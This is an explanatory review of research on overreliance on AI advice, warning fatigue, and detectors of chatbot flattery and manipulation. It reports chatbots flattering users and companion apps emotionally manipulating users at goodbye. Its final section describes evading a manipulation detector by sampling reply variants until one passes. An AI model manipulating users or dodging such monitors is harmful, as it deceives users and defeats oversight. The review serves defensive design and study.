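In most early experiments, people accepted wrong AI advice at least as often with explanations as without them, even though explanations let them inspect the reasoning before accepting the answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that this was a reasonable choice, because people have little reason to read an explanation if checking it takes as much effort as doing the task.

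In five studies, 731 people were given mazes with four possible exits. An AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall when the answer was wrong. Participants could therefore check the answer by following the highlighted route instead of solving the maze.

In the first study, highlighting made no difference on small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25), though the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. On large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, raised overall accuracy, which suggests that people were not merely rejecting more advice.

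The form of the explanation also mattered. A written list of turns ("left, up, right, up") contains the same information as a highlighted route, but a reader has to trace it square by square. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, such complex explanations did not reduce over-reliance, even on hard mazes. When people could give up some of their pay for the AI's help, they valued the simple explanation more.

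In another of the five studies, people relied less on wrong answers when they could earn a bonus for accuracy. But such rewards don't always restore good judgement. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to mostly wrong AI advice almost stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer. Rewarding accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still admitted this far less often than people without an AI. Without a reward, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so the advice must have led some of them to answer wrongly where they would otherwise have been right.

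Explanations are unusually easy to check in a maze, because people can see where the walls are. A chatbot, by contrast, usually explains its answers in fluent prose whether they are right or wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. It also made them more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question.

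### Disclaimers and highlighted words

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a disclaimer with two more elaborate measures in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and could then change their answers. Half of the advice was deliberately wrong.

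One group saw plain advice. A second saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify it. A third saw advice with highlights on words the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth read an argument that supported an answer without naming it, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

The rates below cover cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. The last column calculates d′ from them.

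| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 0.53 |

The researchers measured appropriate reliance as the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed, and only the disclaimer significantly improved it. People who saw highlighted words or an unstated answer followed significantly less of the wrong advice, but they seemed to follow less of the right advice too.

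The evidence for the disclaimer is encouraging but weak. Its p-value was 0.04, and it was the only significant result among 12 comparisons of this ratio across two tasks. The apparent rise in following right advice, from 66% to 71%, could easily be chance. None of the measures significantly changed how many logic questions people got right in the end. Everyone also answered once before seeing the advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing and something few people do before they consult a chatbot.

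In the other task, people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, and no measure significantly improved the ratio. The results for unstated answers show why the ratio can mislead. When the advice left out the final calculation, people followed it less often but were no better at telling good advice from bad. If any move towards the AI's number counts as reliance, they followed good advice 67% of the time instead of 91%, and bad advice 57% instead of 85%. The ratio rose slightly, from 1.07 to 1.18, but d′ went from 0.30 to 0.26.

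Bo and colleagues also asked people how sure they were of each answer. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when people had made the wrong decision about the advice than when they had made the right one. The disclaimer also seemed to help with this. Among people who followed wrong advice from the AI, those who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence.

More recent evidence also suggests that a plain warning can reduce over-reliance. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI gave advice that was systematically wrong for some samples. In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others read the equivalent statement that it was right 80% of the time. Those who read about the 20%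 error rate followed less of the wrong advice and were less likely to repeat the AI's characteristic mistake when they later worked without it.

A general warning about errors and bias reduced this carry-over in a second experiment. In a third, warned participants still made more errors than people who had worked without AI from the start. These results concern wrong advice, so they don't show whether warned participants also rejected more correct advice. The task also favoured warnings, because anyone who doubted the AI could look at the cells.

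Highlighting shows people where to look, but the colours measure the probability a model assigns to each word, not whether the claim is true. A model can split its probability between "large" and "big" when the fact is right, or assign a high probability to every word of a false sentence. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting was the only measure that made people rate the advice as less accurate, less helpful and less of a boost to their confidence. Some users in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) called word-level marks an "attention guide", but others complained that they couldn't tell where the uncertainty values came from, or that the AI's certainty didn't match the quality of its answers.

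### Hedges, sources and contradictions

A chatbot can also express doubt in its own sentences. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% for both "I'm fairly sure it's" and "I would answer it's", and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so only the large differences mean much.

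Hedges clearly change how much people rely on an answer, but whether they improve judgement depends on which answers the model hedges. If a model hedged half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, and began the rest with "I would answer it's", then at the rates above people would rely on 36% of the wrong answers and 62% of the right ones. If it instead hedged 30% of both kinds, people would rely on 49% of both. The hedges would then make people more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

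*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that, in an experiment with a search engine built on a language model, first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but...") reduced people's agreement with the answers and their intention to trust the search engine. Lower agreement improves judgement only if agreement falls more for wrong answers than for right ones. Kim and colleagues conclude from several such studies that only some ways of expressing uncertainty help people rely on a model appropriately.

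Links to sources performed better in the Theta experiment, where they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They made people more likely to accept right answers, though by less than explanations did, and less likely to accept wrong ones. On the cost-benefit account, this may be because a link lets a reader check a claim in a minute without researching the question from scratch.

The benefit may shrink in everyday use. Participants in the search-engine experiment rarely clicked on links, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they offer little support for an answer. A reader who doesn't open a link may take its presence as a sign that the answer is reliable.

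People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction is easy to check because readers can see both statements on the screen. But Kim and colleagues used contradictions that the models had produced naturally, and only three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. Something else about those three questions may have made people suspicious. The comparison also doesn't show whether readers would reject a right answer that came with a muddled explanation, which they might well do.

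### Feeling that one understands the machine

Yazan and colleagues found evidence against an assumption behind several of these measures, that people who know more about AI will use it more carefully. They told 407 people in Britain about an invented city where experts recommended setting aside money for the risks of a flood-barrier project. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. Depending on the version of the experiment, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget then rejected it, while 9.5% of those who had first rejected it changed to approval.

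People who said they were more familiar with AI terms were more likely to side with the assistant in their final decisions (standardised coefficient 0.18), although they rated its competence slightly lower. Praise and emojis had no detectable effect on these decisions.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that people more familiar with AI may overrate their ability to judge its advice, or may follow the advice without thinking highly of its source. Both explanations are untested. The researchers asked people to rate their own familiarity, so the ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge. Studies with objective tests have found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it. The budget question had no right answer, so the result shows more reliance but not necessarily more over-reliance.

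Confidence can also lead people to rely on AI too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. The effect may depend on what people feel confident about, since those who think they are good at the task may ignore the AI, while those who think they are good at judging AI may feel safe following it. The same paper argues that a clear, confident explanation can also create false confidence, because readers find it hard to tell whether they have understood an argument or only read a fluent one.

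This makes it more plausible that a flattery label could backfire by making users think they understand the chatbot, as Ibrahim and colleagues feared. But participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment saw no label and took no lesson, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about what a warning would do.

### What a reader can check after a rhetoric warning

The measures that improved judgement most convincingly gave people something they could check quickly, such as a highlighted path that ran through a wall or a link to a source. A rhetoric warning usually offers less. If a reply is tagged "flattery", the user can reread it and confirm that it flatters her, but checking whether the advice is good takes as much work as it would without the tag. She will therefore probably either ignore the tag or distrust the whole reply.

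Tags are more useful when they point to something the reader can easily check. The café investor who sees "false deadline" can ask her friend whether the money has to arrive tonight, and if she sees a tag for an appeal to authority, she can look up the expert. Ease of checking may also explain why the watchdog's alerts helped most clearly with the choice between two hotels, whose prices and ratings people could check with a click.

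Flattery about a personal decision is the hardest case, partly because users seldom find out whether the advice was right. In four experiments, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted their reliance to an adviser's quality only when the researchers told them the correct answers. Otherwise, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them as well as one that had always been right. True claims had an advantage over false ones only in interactive conversations, and only when people were already confident of the truth. That advantage wouldn't help a user who is confident but wrong about a quarrel with her sister.

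A flattered user also has little motive to check the AI's reasoning. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, and a flattering AI repeats the conclusion the user already held.

A warning can at least be worded so that it doesn't give the user a second verdict to follow blindly. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who had to choose between sending medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, they called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged features of the case, their decisions remained unbiased.

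A tag that describes a reply without telling the user to reject it would also leave her to rely on her own judgement. That protected the people handling emergencies because their judgement was sound, but a flattered user would be relying on the judgement the chatbot has been praising. To give her something to check, the warning would have to add what the reply left out, for instance by asking how she would cover her rent if the café closed in a year.

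## Do people stop noticing warnings they see often?

Even a well-worded warning doesn't help people who have stopped reading warnings. In the watchdog experiment, about 13 in 28 replies carried an alert. At that rate, someone who read 50 replies a day would see more than 8,000 alerts a year. The trials of chatbot warnings each lasted only one session, so the best evidence on the effects of repetition comes from web browsers, phones and hospitals.

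### Two reasons to ignore a warning

Habituation is declining attention to a repeated signal. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, describe it as unconscious. The first time someone sees a warning, she forms a mental model of it. If the next warning matches, she relies on the model and looks less closely. Her attention recovers if the warning looks different, or if she hasn't seen it for a while and the model has faded.

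People also ignore warnings deliberately. A cook whose smoke alarm goes off whenever she makes toast still hears it, but she has good reason to ignore it. She would ignore a new sound too if toast still set it off, so she needs a more accurate alarm. A warning needs to look or sound different when it is accurate but people have stopped noticing it.

### How fast attention fades

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling after that. Warnings that kept changing their appearance held attention better. Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues found the same result with eye tracking (*Your Memory is Working Against You*, 2016).

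Each of those experiments took place in one sitting. Vance and colleagues extended the method to five days, during which 15 people each viewed 160 images of warnings a day in a scanner. Half of the warnings looked the same every time, while the others varied, for example by turning red or jiggling.

The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. People made about 0.76 fewer fixations at the fourth viewing of the day than at the first, a drop of about 0.25 per viewing. They regained 0.37 overnight, about half of the loss. Over the week, the daily average fell from 9.1 to 7.35. Varying the warnings slowed the decline by about a third within a day and by about a fifth across the week.

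Looking slightly less at a picture in a scanner is very different from ignoring real danger, so Vance and colleagues also ran a trial on people's own phones. In it, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps each weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a notice listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that could delete their photos, charge their credit card, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and had tested them on these rules.

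| Permission notice | Rejected risky apps at the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Kept changing its appearance | 87% | 76% |

The students saw fewer than five notices a day, so warnings can lose their effect even when they aren't constant. Some of the decline may have been deliberate. The apps were secretly safe, so students who installed one that seemed risky without harm had reason to take the next notice less seriously. But the varied notices were no more accurate than the fixed ones, so the 21-point gap between the groups (with a margin of error of about 15 points) probably comes from a difference in attention.

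The analysis covered only notices that listed a dangerous permission. Students who saw varied notices may have read them more carefully, or they may have become more likely to reject any app, including safe ones.

An older experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues summarise, gives more reason to worry about a chatbot that tags its replies. People dismissed the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and when its text then changed, only 14% noticed immediately. In a later experiment, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. Tags that differ only in their wording could have the same problem. After seeing a small grey "flattery" label a hundred times, the café investor may not notice that the next one reads "false deadline".

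### Doctors who override most alerts

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous drug combinations. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies of these alerts. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts, depending on the study.

Many of the overrides were sensible, so habituation may not explain them. Experts who checked them against guidelines and patients' records judged between 29.4% and 100% appropriate. Doctors often explained that they would monitor the patient, or that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble.

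An override rate by itself reveals little about whether people are ignoring warnings that deserve attention. In a study by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode 77% of alerts about drug allergies and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function. Experts considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides.

The review recommends revising or switching off the kinds of alert that doctors are usually right to override. This is reasonable, but the 23 studies were observational and did not test whether doctors then pay more attention to the remaining alerts.

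A hospital that removes unnecessary alerts could easily misread a drop in its override rate. If doctors override 90 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 60 that they were right to override, the rate drops from 90% to 75% (30 of 40) even if nobody's behaviour changes. A better measure is how many of the important alerts doctors follow before and after the change.

Users would have good reason to ignore a chatbot tool that tagged every compliment, since most compliments, such as praise for someone's taste in museums, do no harm. Tagging only serious cases would help, but it could strengthen the implied truth effect, in which users assume that the tool has approved everything it leaves untagged. The tool would have to make clear which replies it leaves untagged and why.

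### Browser warnings that people heed

Some common warnings do work. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked past a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't verify that its connection to a site is secure.

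Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's SSL warnings, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013). The researchers suggested that users were ignoring valid warnings, or that Chrome was showing so many invalid ones that people had grown tired of them, but click counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

Google then redesigned the warning, as *Improving SSL Warnings* describes. The designers first tried better text, and then what they call opinionated design, which uses visual cues to favour the safe choice. According to SecurityWeek, the final version had a prominent "Back to safety" button and hid the link to the site in an "Advanced" section. Felt gives the results in a set of slides:

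| Version | Times shown | Users who stayed away from the site |
|---|---|---|
| Old warning | 4,551 | 30.9% |
| New text | 4,075 | 32.1% |
| Opinionated design | 4,644 | 58.3% |

Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success* reports that the share of people who turned back rose from 37% to 62% after Google released the new warning to all Chrome users. But people understood the new warning no better than the old one, and the researchers worried that some turned back only because they never found the link to continue.

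Steering people without informing them is easier to defend in a browser than in a chatbot, because people usually lose little by leaving a suspicious site. Someone who leaves a conversation because one reply was flattering also loses the good advice in it. A prominent button in a chat might be more useful if it showed the case against the user's plan.

People's own experience also affects how they respond to warnings. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that Chrome users clicked past about a fifth of malware warnings, and that their browsing history influenced which ones they heeded. Similarly, a regular chatbot user who has mostly received useful answers may give little weight to a single warning tag.

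### Catching people between tasks

A warning can also fail when it appears while someone is busy. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, had 24 people memorise a seven-digit code and respond to permission warnings. When the warning appeared while they were holding the code in mind, they responded wrongly 22.9% of the time. When it appeared after they had recalled the code, the rate was 8.8%, about the same as when they had no code to remember (7.4%).

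The researchers then worked with Google engineers on a more realistic test. They asked 856 people to watch a short video and write a description of it. A message offering to remove unwanted software from the browser appeared at one of nine moments.

| What people were doing when the message appeared | Ignored it |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a page to load | 22% |
| Waiting for a video to process | 24% |
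| Finishing a video | 44% |
| Opening the first page | 45% |
| Moving to another website | 46% |
| Moving the mouse to close the window | 74% |
| Typing | 78% |
| Watching a video | 79% |
| Copying a confirmation code | 87% |

People counted as ignoring the message only if they pressed neither of its buttons, so clicking "Dismiss" counted as a response. The percentages therefore show how many people responded to the message, not how many followed its advice. People who saw it late in the task had less time to respond, but Jenkins and colleagues adjusted for this.

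In a chat, the natural pause comes while the user waits for the next reply, and one of the worst moments for a pop-up is while she is typing. By the time she is waiting, she has answered the reply that triggered the alert, but she may not have acted on it. The café investor could still learn that the deadline is false before she borrows.

*Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds* (Parker, 2025) describes a study led by Xuecong Lu in which people became more vulnerable to fraudulent emails when their attention was divided. Brief reminders improved their detection even during heavy multitasking, according to Binghamton University. This may be because the reminders were about the task at hand, judging emails, while the browser message had nothing to do with the video. If so, a tag on the reply someone is reading should work better than a pop-up about chatbots in general.

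Designers could go further and interrupt users only when they are about to make a decision. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite experiments with "attractors", features that briefly block a risky action to draw attention to important information. People who saw them were two to three times more likely to make an informed choice. A tool for chatbots could show no warning for ordinary compliments, then show a single one when the café investor opens the lender's loan form and can still change her mind.

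### A short alert with more behind it

An alert also has to be short enough to read many times and detailed enough to be useful. The interviews for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* suggest layering the detail. Participants liked having 17 manipulation tactics grouped under three kinds of pressure, and one called the groups "intuitive". They still valued the name of the exact tactic but preferred to look it up themselves. The finished interface therefore shows every user one notice and makes the rest optional.

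The 12 participants came from the researchers' networks, all had or were studying for a degree, and each session lasted about 45 minutes. The interface was new to them, so we can't tell from their reactions whether people would still open the explanations after a few weeks. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention a longer trial of a related tool, Dark Pita, which points out manipulative design on websites and lets users alter it. Fifteen people used it for two weeks, but the study did not measure whether it changed their behaviour.

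A longer chatbot trial could borrow Bravo-Lillo's method by showing people tags for several weeks, then changing the wording of one and checking who notices. That would be more reliable than asking whether they remember seeing a label, since people sometimes remember labels they never saw, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

### Reminders that a companion is not human

Some warnings repeat on a schedule, whatever the user is doing. A New York law, for instance, requires companion chatbots to display a notice that they aren't human and repeat it at least every three hours. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in a 2026 opinion paper that such reminders may be ineffective or even harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains their reasons.

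They point out that people who form attachments to chatbots already know the chatbots aren't human. The AI labels in earlier experiments did not reduce persuasion or the influence of flattery, perhaps for the same reason, but those experiments did not measure attachment.

The researchers also argue that reminders could strengthen attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because they believe that, unlike a person, it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer. But if users already know that their companion is a machine, as the first argument assumes, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it. It could encourage them only by bringing the fact to mind as they decide what to share, which is possible but untested.

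Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's concern about distress is more convincing, because a reminder can hurt even when it tells people something they already know. They cite research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people draw comfort from a chatbot but are also sad that it isn't human. They fear that reminders could make isolated users feel more alone and, in the worst case, contribute to suicidal thoughts. As evidence for the risk of suicidal thoughts, they cite the final message of a young person who had wanted to join a chatbot in its reality. One message can't establish what a reminder would do, but the possible harm is serious enough to test for.

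Heavy users would see the most reminders, so they would probably get used to them the most. Their distress might fade along with their attention, which would make the reminders both less harmful and less useful. Or they might stop reading the reminders but still feel interrupted by them.

The researchers do not reject reminders altogether, and they expect less harm from them in less emotional conversations. Campos-Castillo told Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, that wording and timing need careful thought. A reminder on a three-hour timer could appear just as someone is describing how lonely she feels, because its timing doesn't depend on the conversation. A trial could randomly assign users of AI companions to timed reminders, reminders delayed until an emotional conversation ends, or no reminders, and track their loneliness and hours of use for several weeks.

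## How accurate can a detector of flattery and persuasion be?

A timed reminder doesn't depend on what the chatbot says, but live annotation needs software that can identify which replies to tag within seconds. The trials of DISARM and the watchdog avoided much of this problem. DISARM's tags came from the chatbot's own plans, and the watchdog checked for patterns that the researchers had told the chatbot to produce. A detector in everyday use would have only the text, and people who read the same text often disagree about whether it is flattery.

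### The same words can be flattery or fair praise

Suppose a chatbot tells the café investor that she has good instincts about people. The same sentence is flattery if she has already lost money on two friends, but fair praise if she has always chosen well. The chat may not include the facts needed to tell which it is.

Flattery can be hard to tell apart from warmth or politeness. In *SyPS* (2026), people labelled a reply sycophantic if it endorsed the user's view uncritically, but not if it expressed empathy while also giving an independent assessment. People and an AI labeller disagreed about some replies because emotional support was hard to distinguish from flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* likewise found that people tend to see empathy and sycophancy in the same replies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that what reads as manipulative flattery in American English may be ordinary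 politeness elsewhere.

Experts also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, asked 106 experts to rate 24 descriptions of chatbot behaviour from "highly non-sycophantic" to "highly sycophantic". Only about 18% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the behaviours. The rest came from the experts' differing standards and from noise. The average of all 106 ratings was very reliable (0.96 out of 1). By the standard formula, a reliability of 0.8 would require about 18 experts, but studies of detectors usually have two or three people label each reply.

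The experts mostly agreed that "unwarranted praise" is sycophantic, but a detector would first have to determine whether the praise was unwarranted. When a description mentioned only a deferential tone, their average rating was close to neutral.

### Why DISARM's classifier failed

Two people who label replies will sometimes agree by luck. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

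κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each tag 10 of 100 replies as flattery. If they tagged at random, they would still agree on about 82 replies, nearly all of them untagged (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). If they actually agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Even with 90% agreement, they have only five tagged replies in common, and each has tagged five that the other did not.

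Two of the researchers who built DISARM had about this much difficulty when they independently labelled 100 of the chatbot's replies. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports kappas of 0.352 to 0.486 between the two researchers, and of 0.010 to 0.106 between them and a language model that did the same job. In the example above, a kappa of 0.10 would mean that the model and a person tagged about two of the same replies, when chance alone would give one.

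They therefore gave up on the classifier and relied on the chatbot's plans. A plan, though, may include flattery or persuasion that a reader can't find in the reply. None of the 12 people in the early interviews rejected a tag outright, but this is weak evidence that the tags were accurate, because people who are told that a reply contains flattery will probably find some.

### Why the watchdog's detector did better

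Detection was easier for the watchdog because the scripted replies followed simple instructions that closely matched the detector's own. For brand bias, the detector had to look for several sentences about one option and one sentence about the other, which is what the researchers had told the chatbot to write.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose the detector by testing nine language models on 90 replies, 30 of which were scripted to contain a flattering or persuasive pattern. The best model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, caught 28 of the 30 patterns (93% recall) and raised five alerts on ordinary replies, so 28 of its 33 alerts were right (85% precision). It classified 92% of all the replies correctly. The worst model caught every pattern, but only because it flagged 84 of the 90 replies, and its precision was 36%.

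During the trial, the detector agreed with the script only about 80% of the time. A drop was likely, because the detector had been chosen for scoring best on just 90 replies, and that score was probably due partly to luck.

These disagreements with the script are not proven errors, because the chatbot wrote its replies live and sometimes left out a scripted pattern or added an unscripted one. To check, two of the researchers read 150 replies without knowing which were meant to contain a pattern. Each found one in 45 of the 51 replies meant to contain a pattern and in 2 of the other 99.

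That check suggests that some of the detector's apparent misses were replies where the pattern never appeared. But the detector also flagged nearly a quarter of the ordinary replies, while each researcher flagged 2%, so most of those alerts were probably mistaken. The researchers did not test whether its alerts named the right pattern.

### Detectors on other text

Language models are fairly good at judging whether a reply is sycophantic. Besides *SyPS*, three studies compared a model's labels with people's: *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), *The Granularity Gap* (2026) and *PersistBench* (2026).

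| | Replies checked | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SyPS* | 500 | 86% | 0.73 |
| *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* | 300 | 82% | 0.63 |
| *The Granularity Gap* | 73 | 96% | 0.78 |
| *PersistBench* | 50 | 78% | 0.54 |

The people in these studies often disagreed with each other. In the study with 300 replies, they agreed 75% of the time, less often than the model agreed with their majority verdict. Schwardmann similarly found that a model's flattery ratings matched people's at least as well as people's matched each other's. In *The Granularity Gap*, kappa between people was 0.58 for a yes-or-no verdict but 0.21 for severity on a five-point scale. An interface that graded flattery as mild or severe would therefore have little human agreement to base its grades on.

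The models may also be answering an easier question than the one a user cares about. In the study with 300 replies, the model's instructions, written by Cheng and colleagues, were to determine whether a reply suggests that the user did something wrong. The text alone is enough to determine that, but not whether the user really did something wrong. To judge the latter, Cheng and colleagues could use the verdicts of a Reddit forum, but a private chat about a sister has no such verdict.

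Identifying which manipulation tactic a text uses is harder than detecting whether it is manipulative. For *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote conversations in which a chatbot used one of seven manipulation tactics, tried to persuade by any means, or simply helped. People then judged whether each conversation was manipulative and which tactics it contained. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected manipulation with 87% precision and 96% recall. Averaged over all the labels, including the individual tactics, its precision was 59% and its recall 68%. For emotional blackmail, both were below 50%. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reports much worse results on film dialogue. Language models' precision for denial, evasion, feigned innocence and rationalisation was at most 26%, and their recall was at most 14%.

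Gemini's good result on manipulation in general depends on the share of conversations that were manipulative. By the paper's counts, people judged between two thirds and three quarters of the conversations manipulative, so a program that flagged every one would have had about 70% precision and perfect recall. These figures imply that Gemini flagged roughly 30 to 45% of the conversations that people judged not manipulative. Contro and colleagues conclude that such detectors are not ready for real-world monitoring because they would raise too many false alarms for each correct one.

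### Why most alerts could be wrong in everyday use

False alarms become a bigger problem as manipulation becomes rarer. In the watchdog group with dismissable alerts, the detector missed an average of 1.27 of the ten scripted replies and raised an average of 4.07 alerts on the 18 ordinary ones, so 8.73 of its 12.80 alerts (68%) were correct.

Now suppose that only 50 in 1,000 replies contain a pattern, and that the detector still catches 87% of patterns and flags 23% of ordinary replies. It would raise about 44 correct alerts and 215 false ones, so only 17% of its alerts would be right. The general formula is

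precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of replies that contain a pattern (the base rate), r is recall, and f is the share of ordinary replies that trigger an alert.

| Replies that contain a pattern | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|
| 36% (as in the trial) | 68% |
| 18% | 46% |
| 9% | 28% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 4% |

The true base rate depends on the chatbot and the conversation. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for its chatbot Claude, which had a sycophancy rate of 18% in conversations where users pushed back and 9% in others. At either rate, more than half of this detector's alerts would be wrong.

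Better recall would barely make the watchdog's alerts more accurate. With a base rate of 5%, if its detector caught every pattern but raised as many false alarms, only 19% of its alerts would be right. For half of them to be right, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in 20 ordinary replies instead of nearly one in four. If the detector matched the two researchers who checked the script, about 70% of its alerts would be right.

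Making a detector stricter about what it flags reduces false alarms but increases misses. The AI labeller in *The Granularity Gap* raised no false alarms on 64 acceptable replies but missed three of the nine sycophantic ones. Sixty-four replies are too few to show that false alarms are very rare, because the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%. If it were, and 5% of all replies were sycophantic, fewer than half of the labeller's alerts would be right.

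A detector could also watch for one recognisable behaviour at a moment when it is common. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion chatbots replied when users said goodbye. Across five apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as protesting that the user was leaving too soon. The two people who labelled the replies agreed almost perfectly, with agreement scores between 0.91 and 1 for each app. A detector that checked only replies to goodbyes would have clearer examples to learn from and a base rate as high as the watchdog's, but it would miss any manipulation earlier in the conversation.

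### What a mistaken alert does

False alarms do more harm when people fail to recognise and ignore them, as often happened in an experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite. In the experiment, 34 people watched videos of true and false claims, with and without a smartwatch that buzzed and showed a short explanation when it flagged a claim as false. The researchers programmed the watch to be wrong on about one claim in eight. Overall, it still reduced belief in false claims.

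People's belief in a true claim fell by about one point on a seven-point scale when the watch buzzed, and rose by about a point and a half when it did not buzz. When the watch failed to buzz at a false claim, belief hardly changed. The data included few mistakes, and these affected different claims from the correct alerts, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

People in that experiment could search the web to check a claim, but someone who sees a mistaken "flattery" tag has no similar way to check it. If she is grieving, the tag on a kind reply may spoil comfort she had good reason to accept. If the detector misses real flattery, she may trust the reply more because it has no tag, as readers sometimes do with unlabelled headlines.

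### Could a chatbot write around the detector?

The chatbots in these tests were not designed to avoid detection. Contro and colleagues warn that a company that wanted to manipulate its customers could develop models to evade it.

Evading a known detector might not take much skill. Anyone can download the model behind the watchdog and read its definitions in the paper. The lender in the café example could have its chatbot write ten versions of each manipulative reply, run the detector on all of them, and send one that raised no alert. The miss rate in the trial was 12.7%. If each version independently had that chance of getting past the detector, at least one of the ten would do so 74% of the time. Similar versions would tend to be caught together, which would lower the odds, but the lender could keep trying.

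Some evidence suggests that manipulation already takes the forms that are hardest to spot. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 models advise simulated users in 1,000 scenarios, then used another model to score the conversations for 15 manipulation strategies. Vague wording and slanted framing were common, but two blatant strategies, denying facts and doubling down, never appeared in the 13,000 conversations. The researchers suggest that safety training penalises the blatant strategies.

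In a further test, Yue and colleagues instructed one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2, to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. Its scores for emotional blackmail and encouraging dependency fell, but its scores for vague wording and slanted framing rose. They caution that the rise may only reflect more careful phrasing, and that an automated scorer can miss subtle or novel tactics. Their scorer had access to the models' private reasoning as well as their replies, an advantage that a browser extension would usually lack.

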